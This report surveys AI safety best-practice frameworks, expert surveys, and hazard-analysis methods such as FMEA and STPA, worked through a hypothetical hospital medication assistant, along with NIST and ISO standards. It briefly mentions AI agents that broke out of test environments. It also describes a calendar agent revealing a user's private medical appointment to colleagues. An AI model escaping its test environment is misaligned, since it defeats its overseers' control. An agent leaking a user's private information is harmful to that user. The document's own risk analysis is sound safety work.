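# AI safety best-practice frameworks: what they offer across industries, what they cost, and how they apply to systems with no track record

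## What counts as a best practice in AI safety, and who decides?

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence systems, including accidents, deliberate misuse and systems that escape their operators' control. Specialists have published a lot of advice on it, much of it labelled best practice. A best practice is a way of working that people recommend to a whole field because of measured results or, if there are none, expert agreement. A framework organises such practices into steps, roles and documents for managing risk. It may be voluntary guidance from a government or industry body, a standard that auditors certify organisations against, or a company's own policy. Practitioners apply frameworks as part of their job of assessing or reducing the risks of an AI system in an organisation that builds or uses it.

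In AI safety, a hazard is a state of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, while risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A wet floor in a busy corridor is a hazard; the risk depends on how likely someone is to slip and how bad the injury would be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer this meaning of risk to the wider one in general management standards, which covers any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. Under the wider meaning, a late product launch and an injured customer go into the same risk register.

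Most recent guidance concerns general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks. The same chatbot may draft a contract, correct a computer program and answer a question about a rash. The most capable general-purpose systems are called frontier AI. Existing standards for AI risk largely predate frontier AI and mostly address narrow systems, which are built for a single job.

### The five stages of risk management

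Risk-management standards differ in layout but typically share five stages, according to Ziosi and colleagues. A school canteen that feeds children with peanut allergies can illustrate these stages.

In **planning**, the school decides what the exercise covers and how much risk it will accept. It includes packed lunches as well as kitchen meals because the children share tables. The staff decide that no child with a known allergy may receive a plate with peanut in it, and they accept a slower lunch queue as a result. In **identification**, they look for what could go wrong. A supplier may change a sauce recipe, someone may use the same serving spoon for different dishes, or a substitute cook may never have seen the allergy list.

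**Analysis** means estimating how likely each of these is and how much harm it would cause. The spoon moves between dishes every day but carries only traces, while the substitute comes twice a year and might serve a full portion. In **evaluation**, the staff compare these estimates with the rule they set at the start and find neither situation acceptable. **Mitigation** means reducing the risk, so the kitchen stops buying peanuts and someone pins the allergy list, with photographs, above the counter. The staff then reassess the remaining risk and keep reducing it until it meets their rule. Throughout all five stages, they keep records, watch for changes and talk to the parents.

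The canteen's staff know what they serve and to whom, and schools have an operating record to learn from, meaning data on how a system, or one much like it, has performed and failed in real use. A developer of general-purpose AI, by contrast, runs into difficulty as early as planning. Planning normally starts from the product's intended use, but Ziosi and colleagues argue that the developer must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. They describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

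### Measured results and expert agreement

Suppose a school wants to know whether banning peanuts protects children better than seating those with allergies separately. A local authority could have some schools do one and some the other, count the allergic reactions over several years, and recommend the policy with the better record. If nobody had counted, the authority could still ask forty doctors and school cooks and recommend what most of them favoured. This is often sensible and sometimes the only option, but the recommendation would then rest on what informed people expect to work rather than on measured results, and informed people can all overlook the same thing.

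Best practices in AI safety rest mostly on practitioners' opinions. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of frontier AI companies. In its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the companies' specialists concede that the science of measuring AI safety is relatively immature and that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable consensus in 2026, which they attributed to the pace of technical change. They also warned that some newer safety practices fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

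### The 2023 survey

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the best-documented attempt to establish what experts agree on, though it is now more than three years old. It reports a survey about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the researchers defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They wrote to 92 specialists in these companies, universities and civil society, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what the companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements came from what companies already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature and conversations with colleagues.

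Agreement was very high. The average statement had the support of 85.2% of respondents, and all but one of the 50 won a majority. Seven reached 98%:

- risk assessment before deployment
- tests for dangerous capabilities
- audits of models by third parties
- red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses
- safety restrictions on how customers may use a model
- monitoring of systems in use
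- internal review of research before publication

Respondents gave the least support to practices that involve a company's rivals or its pace: notifying other companies before a release (a mean rating of 0.4), not deploying models far more capable than any existing one (0.6), and letting companies scrutinise one another (0.7). Company staff rated mutual scrutiny higher than academics did (1.2 against 0.3), though with so few respondents the gap may be due to chance.

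When asked about enterprise risk management, the organisation-wide approach that general standards describe, 25.5% of the AI experts surveyed answered "I don't know", and the researchers concluded that many did not know what it was. This is a minor result, but it matters for anyone who hopes to borrow from older industries. The researchers suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

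The survey was not designed to show whether any of the 50 practices reduces harm, and it could not do so. The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons. The wording was abstract, so respondents could agree that companies should commission outside audits without knowing who the auditor would be, what access the auditor would get or what would follow from a bad result. The researchers suspected that this had increased agreement, but defended the wording as a foundation for more concrete work. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds per statement. Company staff were the largest group, with 25 respondents, and were more favourable on average (1.54) than academics (1.16) or civil society (1.36). The researchers acknowledged that their list of experts probably leaned towards people they knew.

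They did offer a simple model of where such agreement leads. Companies try out different ways of governing themselves, best practices emerge from the trials, standards bodies adopt them, and legislators turn the standards into law. They added that in reality the steps often run in parallel.

### Who has issued guidance since

On 27 October 2023, days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of nine practices. The first is responsible capability scaling, under which a company decides in advance on risk thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are missing. The others are evaluation and red teaming, information sharing, security, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, monitoring for misuse, and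 checks on training data. Many leading companies had already committed to six of the nine that July. The government called the list a potential menu for a very small number of companies, required none of it, and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable.

The Frontier Model Forum drew its early best practices from interviews and workshops at its own member firms. Some of the advice is concrete and useful. Evaluators should test the whole product as well as the model inside it, since the safeguards sit around the model. They should vary the wording of their questions, because small changes can greatly alter the results. In many cases they should measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a system adds beyond what a web search already supplies. The companies are a natural source of such know-how, but less suited to judging whether their own methods are good enough. In a separate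 technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Forum refers to "emerging industry practices" and presents them as a snapshot of a fast-moving science.

METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 version) compares what twelve developers have promised in their published policies. Model weights, which appear in the table below, are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

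| Element | What the company undertakes | Policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Limit access to, or use of, dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Policy updates | Revise the policy over time | 12 |
| Model weight security | Protect the weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | Name the capabilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
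| Halting deployment | State when it would stop a release | 9 |
| Evaluation frequency | State when and how often it will test | 9 |
| Halting development | State when it would stop building a model | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Test so as not to understate what a model can do | 7 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and revision, the commitments that leave them the most discretion. Fewer say what would make them stop. Only seven commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities in testing, although a threshold offers little protection if the test underestimates the model. METR also stresses that policies with the same element can differ substantially. These counts show how far the companies' written policies have converged, but not whether companies with a halting clause cause less harm than those without one.

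Some of these elements have reached the last step of the 2023 model. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer chooses those thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. It requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their AI model has not yet reached. Thresholds thus became a legal matter through expert agreement and company custom, as the 2023 model described, but without the measured results one might have hoped for.

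The most detailed guidance is also the narrowest. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice document. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run tests that software grades, often using another language model. It recommends that they write down why they are testing, define the capability in question, and choose tests that match it. It also recommends checking whether a test has become too easy to separate strong models, whether a model may have seen the questions in training, and how the automatic grades compare with human judgements on a representative sample.

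That last piece of advice comes closer to measured results than almost anything in the earlier documents, because an evaluator can count how often the software and the humans disagree. But it establishes only the quality of a measurement. The network left the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator who follows every step will have a sound score but no advice on whether a model with that score is safe enough to use. The network also left out red teaming, studies of how a model tends to behave, and the special problems of testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. It will turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests and studies frontier models.

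AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement published on 12 October, says that rapid progress in capabilities has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, especially as risks now emerge earlier, during development. Risk assessment before deployment, one of the two highest-rated practices in the 2023 survey, comes too late for a harm that occurs while the company is still training or testing the model. AISI proposed to work out better practices with the industry. These could later inform formal standards, but AISI said that it was not seeking to impose requirements.

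### Who decides, and what would settle it

The labels "early", "emerging" and "best" practice describe roughly the same state of knowledge in AI safety, so they are a poor guide to the evidence behind a document. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of initial guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs. The company called them best practices and said in the same sentence that it expected them to evolve. Two months later, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) examined the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave, and found little independent guidance on writing them.

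Companies and the specialists around them propose the practices, and government institutes convene the discussion and refine the methods. It is not settled who decides how much risk is acceptable, the question that the canteen staff answered first. In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took this up in November 2026, after a year in which AI agents had broken out of test environments. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harm. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. It wants the government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. That seems right, because an expert on red teaming has no special standing to say how many failures the public should put up with.

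Whether a practice works is a separate question that evidence could settle, but only if the practice is specified so closely that two companies claiming to follow it are doing the same thing. In 2023 the British government suggested a test for risk thresholds that could also be applied to practices, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached the threshold. "Commission an outside audit" fails this kind of test, but it could pass if rewritten as "Give an outside auditor four weeks with the finished model, and publish the findings before release."

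Researchers would then need to compare outcomes at companies that follow the practice with outcomes at companies that do not. Incident reports in a common format would be the obvious source of data, but the committee lists the absence of mandatory reporting and of independent verification of safety claims among its ten gaps. The worst harms will hopefully stay too rare to compare. Researchers could measure a proxy instead, such as how many deliberately planted flaws a red team finds, but they would not know how well success in a trial carries over to real use.

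All this takes time, and AISI's October statement suggests that a practice may soon be out of date. A three-year comparison of two ways of testing models could easily finish after people have stopped using both. Rules about organisations, such as who may stop a release and who must hear about an incident, probably go out of date more slowly than rules about models, so they look like better candidates for a first proper comparison.

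## What do hazard-analysis methods from older industries give AI practitioners?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for what could go wrong with a system. It covers the identification and analysis stages of risk management, and older industries have detailed written instructions for doing it. Mylius (2025) found in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that frontier AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but set out no systematic method for finding hazards.

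Researchers have mainly tried to apply two of these methods to AI. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) began in military engineering in the 1940s, and engineers later used it on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. A team lists how each part or step can fail and ranks the failures by score. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the late 2000s. Analysts use it to look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback in a whole system, including the people in it.

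A hypothetical hospital has just bought an assistant built on a general-purpose language model, an AI trained on large amounts of text to generate more. The assistant reads a patient's records and drafts a list of the medicines and doses the patient should be taking. It drafts 500 lists a day, and a clinician checks and signs each one before anyone acts on it. No other hospital has used this assistant or anything much like it.

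### FMEA: scoring failures one at a time

Hospitals already use FMEA on their own procedures, and they start with a map of the work. As *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes it, people from several professions set out every step of a workflow and try to predict what could fail at each. The whole method runs as follows:

1. List the steps of the process, or the functions of the system.
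2. For each one, list the ways it can go wrong, which engineers call failure modes.
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often the failure occurs, from 1 to 10.
5. Look at the existing checks and score how hard it is to detect the failure before it does harm, from 1 to 10, where 10 is the hardest.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.
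7. Choose remedies, starting with the highest number, then score again.

The hospital's team might come up with these three failures, among others:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits a drug the patient needs | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
| The draft lists an allergy the patient does not have | 5 | 3 | 9 | 135 |
| The draft gives a dose in the wrong unit | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

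An invented allergy scores high on detection, meaning it is hard to detect, because clinicians rarely question an allergy warning and nothing in the records contradicts it. A wrong unit, such as milligrams for micrograms, multiplies the dose by a thousand and could kill, but the team thinks it will be rare. Based on these scores, the team should address omitted drugs first and wrong units last.

The ranking depends on guesses about occurrence. If the team raises its guess for the wrong unit from 2 to 4, the number becomes 9 × 4 × 6 = 216, and the last priority becomes the first. Even a 3 would be enough, giving 162. Suppose a 2 on the team's scale means one list in 10,000 and a 4 means one in 1,000. At 500 lists a day, that is a wrong unit every 20 days or every two days. A hospital with an operating record could check which rate is closer, but this one has none, so the most persuasive person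 in the meeting may end up setting its safety priorities.

Multiplying the scores also hides information that the separate scores show. The wrong unit is the most severe failure in the table but ranks last because the team expects it to be rare. The gap between 140 and 135 means very little, since nobody can say that a severity of 7 is exactly seven times as bad as a severity of 1.

Hospitals also have no agreed score above which they must act. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in children's hospital care, lists studies with different thresholds. One scored severity only up to 5 and treated anything above 65 as high risk. Another, on drug infusions, set the threshold at 150, and a third, on medication in neonatal intensive care, set it at 212.5. With a threshold of 150, the invented hospital would flag none of its three failures unless somebody changed that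 2 to a 3.

The table is still useful because it shows the team which guess to replace first. The team could run the assistant on a few thousand old records and count the wrong units. It could also add a safeguard that makes the guess matter less, such as a simple program that compares every dose with a table of permitted doses. The program would catch a thousandfold error whether or not the clinician noticed it. If that lowered the detection score from 6 to 2, the wrong unit would stay at the bottom of the table for any occurrence score up to 7. The 2 is also a guess, but the team could easily check it by feeding the program lists with wrong doses and counting how many it stops.

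### STPA: looking for unsafe instructions

FMEA suits machines whose parts break, but many accidents happen when every part works as designed, because the parts and the people interact badly. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as an example. Besides the faulty sensors and badly designed automation, the US House of Representatives found commercial pressure, wrong assumptions about how pilots would perform, and a culture of concealment. Dobbe argues that a well-performing model is likewise not enough to make an AI system safe.

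In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, the main loss is harm to a patient from medicines, and the main hazard is a signed medication list that does not match what the patient should be taking.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. Managers decide how many lists each clinician must check. The clinician signs, corrects or rejects the draft, and nurses give the drugs. The supplier updates the model. Information should also flow back from nurses and patients to the clinician, and from the clinician to the managers and the supplier.

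In the third step, the analysts go through every instruction and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the clinician's signature, they might write:

- **Not given:** the clinician leaves a correct list unsigned, and the patient misses a dose.
- **Given when it should not be:** the clinician signs a wrong list.
- **Given at the wrong time:** the clinician signs before the morning's blood results arrive.
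- **In force for too long:** the signed list still applies after the patient's kidneys have got worse.

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. A competent clinician might sign a wrong list because the last 200 drafts were right and they expect the next one to be right too. This tendency to trust a machine too readily is called automation bias. The screen might also show the draft without the records behind it, or the supplier might have changed the model overnight without telling anyone on the ward. Checking 500 lists a day at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours of clinicians' time, and managers might have cut that time to save money when they bought the assistant.

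The FMEA table has no place for most of this. It treats the clinician's check as a fixed safeguard with a fixed score, but the quality of the check depends on how good the assistant seems. Suppose an update makes omitted drugs rarer, and their occurrence score falls from 4 to 3. Clinicians see fewer mistakes and relax, and the detection score rises from 5 to 7. The risk priority number then goes up from 140 to 147, even though the model has improved. A careful team could add a row for "clinician signs without reading", and good hospital FMEAs do cover people's work as well as equipment. But no step in FMEA would lead the team to connect that row with the assistant's accuracy or with the managers' decision about staffing.

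Another advantage of STPA for a system with no precedent is that analysts don't need to know how often events occur. They can record that a silent update might mislead a clinician without knowing how often suppliers make such updates. The drawback is that STPA produces a long, unranked list of scenarios, and the missing operating record becomes a problem again when someone has to decide which to address first.

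### What practitioners thought of the methods in 2022

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of how AI practitioners see these methods. Between June and August 2022, the researchers interviewed 30 people at six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as discrimination. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. Most interviews lasted an hour. In the second half, the interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre to explain failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and a new surgical technique to explain system theoretic process analysis (STPA), and about ten minutes discussing it. Participants then talked through how they would apply the method to a system they had assessed before.

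In their existing practice, participants shared no definition of social and ethical risk and usually began by brainstorming possible harms, alone or in a group. Four of the six companies had formal ethics reviews, though some were optional for product teams. After a launch, participants had no rigorous way to find such harms unless users, journalists or outside auditors reported them. A developer might therefore have only a poor record of how even a widely used system had operated.

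Participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a sound structure. They liked FMEA's ordered steps, which a few recognised from exercises they already did. They also liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it considers the connections between systems. Many would have wanted to use either method earlier in development, when designs are easier to change.

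Participants had difficulty when they tried to apply the steps. Listing a system's functions requires telling them apart, and a research scientist pointed out that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, with no boundaries between them. Participants had a similar problem drawing a control structure for a model. They could name many failures but doubted that they could name them all. They also worried about systems, such as language models, that have no defined application or a great many. If nobody knows who will use a system and for what, the team cannot define a failure or judge how severe it would be.

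These objections are a much bigger problem for the developer of a general-purpose model than for the hospital, which knows what its assistant is for and who will sign the lists. The hospital can treat the model as a single part whose inner workings nobody understands, and analyse everything around it.

Some obstacles had nothing to do with the methods. Companies rewarded product teams for launches and research teams for papers, so a risk assessment looked like a delay. People who found a risk often had no power to get it fixed. Time was short, and one research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product against hostile use. Other practitioners lacked data that represented the people a system would affect. A product manager thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change their incentives before engineers could do such analyses themselves.

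Uncertainty was a theme throughout. One researcher said you could not tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely. The hospital's occurrence scores have the same problem in a less extreme form. An ethicist who reviewed new technologies found the work exciting but said "there is no road map".

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. Participants had no training in safety engineering and gave their first impressions of a method minutes after hearing of it or being reminded of it. None carried out an analysis as part of the study. The researchers recruited through their own networks and participants' recommendations, mostly at large multinational companies and in North America, and confidentiality restricted what some participants could say. The interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they describe practice in 2022. Separating a model's functions is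 still difficult, but companies may no longer be organised as they were then.

A smaller study, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022), supports this. The researchers approached 37 people and interviewed eight for half an hour each, including a safety lead at an autonomous vehicle company. They suspected that others had declined because discussing known risks can create legal liability. Interviewees said that companies mainly used formal methods where regulation required them, and that some organisations avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could later blame them for having known. Only one interviewee described a formal process that the company tracked. Teams kept their analyses in spreadsheets and had to update them by hand. One company liked a new method but found it too complicated for its timetable, and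 another interviewee said that by the time you finish reviewing a system, it has changed and you have to start again.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Martelaro and colleagues also cite safety researchers who question the value of some hazard-analysis methods even in older industries, because hardly anyone has studied how professionals use them and regulation seems to drive their use more than evidence does. AI companies that adopt FMEA or STPA can therefore draw on long experience and widespread acceptance, but it is less certain that measured results support these methods.

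### Trials on AI systems

Researchers have since moved from asking about the methods to trying them. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three kinds of system: one that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that automatically doses insulin for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The sepsis system is the closest to the hospital's assistant, since a clinician makes the final decision. The analysis showed how a baby could be harmed if the clinician overtrusts or misreads an imperfect warning. An audit of the model alone could have found its accuracy acceptable and missed this risk.

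They also found that an AI system's place in the control structure can change. A warning that physicians may ignore is information, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, it is in effect an instruction, whatever the manual calls it. The same would happen with the medication lists if clinicians had to justify every change to a draft in writing but could accept a draft without doing so.

The three analyses produced scenarios that are uncommon in older industries, in which the system's capabilities change after the analysis. A supplier retrains the model, or people put it to new uses, and the safeguards no longer suit the system. For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary, so the researchers narrowed it to making and sharing one particular output. One lead analyst did most of the work, and the researchers admit that another might have drawn the boundaries differently.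 They suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

Language-model agents are harder to analyse because they act as well as advise. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, using tools that list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why. Each tool worked correctly, so a list of the ways each could fail would probably have missed this disclosure. An analyst can find the problem by starting with the loss of the user's privacy as an outcome to prevent.

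The researchers then turned the hazard into a rule that no email may contain information private from its recipient, and proposed enforcing it with software outside the agent. They tested the idea on a formal model, a simplified mathematical description of the agent and its tools. A program searched every sequence of actions up to a set length. It quickly found leaks without the rule but none once the rule was in force, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This is a stronger result than most in AI safety, but it applies only to the formal model. In a real calendar, a person or program must label which information is private, and a wrong label can let a leak through. Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one task because they think it is difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

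Mylius tried STPA on an AI system inside a frontier company and concluded that it can reveal causes of harm, including organisational ones, that unstructured discussion may miss. He does not claim that only STPA could find them. His test was also limited because he compared his results with a published sketch that was not meant to be complete. A fairer trial would give the same system to two teams, one using STPA and the other an ordinary workshop, and have outsiders judge which hazards were real and which ones each team had missed.

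Work on FMEA has focused more on extending the method. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes an "AI-FMEA" that links each failure to its causes, the signals that would reveal it, and controls. It covers failures in data, tools, human work and governance as well as in the model, and adds failures of planning and action for agents. A hospital team could take useful rows from it, such as a change in the documents the assistant searches, or staff not knowing who to report an error to. Even with these rows added, the team would still have to guess how often each failure happens.

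Language models seem more useful for suggesting possible failures than for scoring them. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026), physicists, quality engineers and software developers used four language models to look for failures that an expert FMEA of a radiotherapy-planning system had missed. This is a sensible use because people can easily discard bad suggestions. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, reports that language models speed up the writing of an FMEA and suggest new failures, but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people must check the results. That inconsistency is unsurprising for a new system, since the language model has no operating record to base its estimates on either.

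### The work involved, and where to start

Published figures for analysts' hours are scarce, especially for AI. The best-known figure for STPA comes from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites as evidence that the method need not be a burden. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If part-time meant half-time, the pilot took about five months of one person's work. However, it was about the reliability of Google's services, and the engineers judged in hindsight which incidents they would have prevented.

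*From Silos to Systems* describes the work that went into analysing its AI systems but doesn't give a total. The lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months before analysing the insulin system. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. A company's own staff would already know much of what she learned this way, but they would also have to learn the method. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software that contains machine learning, describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts.

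FMEA is easier to learn, but it takes up the time of many people at once. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed its use in the care of children and adolescents at a hospital for six months. Staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven because participants had no time, and three because the person in charge did not think an analysis necessary. In the remaining case, the unit was interested but found no suitable process. Lack of time was the most common reason for not finishing, even though hospitals know their own procedures far better than anyone knows a new AI system.

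An organisation with limited time could start with a simpler method. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and chose ten that they thought companies could use for catastrophic risks from AI. The ten include system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) but not failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They left out many hardware-reliability methods because they expected hardware failures to matter little in an AI catastrophe. A hospital worried about medication errors faces different risks, so their choice is not a reason for it to give up FMEA.

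The techniques Koessler and Schuett recommend most strongly include organised lists of risk types, tables that rank risks by likelihood and consequence, and a formal procedure for collecting forecasts from experts. They also encourage the use of STPA, but less strongly. Its inventors say it uncovers more causes of accidents than other methods, but Koessler and Schuett report that this is contested and that it may uncover different causes rather than more of them. They therefore advise companies to use several techniques together. They also warn that any technique can create a false sense of security if its users do not know how to apply it or do not know the system.

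They suggest beginning with a bow tie analysis because STPA takes so long to learn and apply. The team writes an unwanted event in the middle of a page, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds the safeguards between them. For the hospital, the event could be a signed list with a wrong dose. One cause would be a wrong unit in the draft, with the table of permitted doses as the safeguard. Another would be an out-of-date body weight, with a rule that nurses weigh every patient on admission as the safeguard. The consequence would be an overdose, and the safeguards against it would be a pharmacist's review before the drug leaves the pharmacy and a nurse's check at the bedside.

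A bow-tie diagram is quick to draw and shows any missing safeguard as a gap. But it treats each cause as a separate line to the event, so it would not show that clinicians check less carefully as the drafts improve, or that the pharmacist relaxes because a clinician has already signed. The hospital could draw the bow tie first, then use STPA only for the signature step, where the assistant's accuracy, the clinician's attention and the managers' staffing decisions affect one another.

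## Can one framework serve every industry?

Standards bodies have written several AI frameworks for organisations of any kind, so the hospital with the medication assistant could adopt the same one as a bank or a water company. With a common framework, each industry would not have to write its own, and a supplier could describe its safety work once for all its customers. But hospitals, banks and water companies guard against different harms and accept different amounts of risk. How useful one framework can be to all of them depends on which parts of risk management differ between industries.

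### What the general frameworks contain

The main American example is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released it in January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops. Organisations use it voluntarily. It has four functions, which Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, describe along these lines:

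- **Govern** means setting up oversight and deciding who is accountable. The hospital might give a named senior doctor the power to switch the assistant off.
- **Map** means describing the system's context and the people it affects. The hospital would write down which wards use the assistant, who signs the lists and which patients a wrong dose would harm most.
- **Measure** means assessing how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, with numbers where possible. The hospital could run the assistant on old records and count the errors.
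- **Manage** means choosing safeguards and monitoring them. One safeguard would be the program that compares every dose with a table of permitted doses.

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems and involve much the same work as the five stages the school canteen went through. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions under them are neither a checklist nor necessarily a sequence of steps. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework and do quite different things. That flexibility suits a document for every industry, but makes it hard to tell whether organisations that use the framework have fewer accidents.

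NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through documents called profiles. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The risks the profile covers include harmful content, breaches of privacy and confabulation, in which a model produces false information, such as the hospital's invented allergies. But the same profile applies to the hospital and to a film studio that uses generative AI.

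Sector profiles are less advanced. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile that will direct operators to specific practices. NIST is also working on a cybersecurity profile, which, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, follows the agency's separate Cybersecurity Framework. That framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. It is run by NIST's NCCoE and held working sessions in spring 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI in general. A company that follows NIST's advice on both AI and cybersecurity therefore has to work with two sets of NIST functions.

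The main framework is changing too. The online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that the White House told the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0, the SI Risk Management Framework, for public comment, with the same four functions. An organisation that starts now can probably rely on those functions, but not on the list of harms under them, which a government can change even when the harms themselves are the same.

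The best-known international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often publish together. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and regular improvements an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements, but the certificate does not establish that any one product is safe. A certified supplier could still sell the hospital an assistant that confuses milligrams with micrograms.

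ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, to AI. It gives guidance on identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these documents with AI companies' own safety frameworks. It reports that both standards make top management accountable for managing risk and assign oversight to separate bodies. ISO/IEC 23894 also has organisations collect public information on comparable systems, but this doesn't help when no comparable systems exist.

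### What a general text leaves blank

All these documents tell an organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. ISO/IEC 23894 covers this under risk criteria, the terms on which an organisation judges whether a risk matters. It leaves the acceptable level to the organisation and lists what to consider: how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, combine them into a level of risk, keep measurements consistent, and deal with several risks at once.

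In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. The industry's limit is less than one such failure per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. The table compares the two texts and includes a guess at what the hospital might write for itself.

| Question | ISO/IEC 23894 | Aviation | The hospital's assistant |
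|---|---|---|---|
| What is the worst outcome? | Decide how to define consequences | The aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | A signed list contains a dose that could kill |
| What is the unit for counting? | Decide how to measure likelihood | Flight hours | Signed lists |
| How often is acceptable? | No figure | Less than once per billion hours | Still blank |
| What about combined failures? | Consider combinations and sequences | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | No single missed check may let the dose through |

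ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, falls between the two. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable, which makes sense for a standard that covers both thermometers and heart pumps. Even a standard for a single industry can be too broad to set a numerical limit, so manufacturers have to set one for each product.

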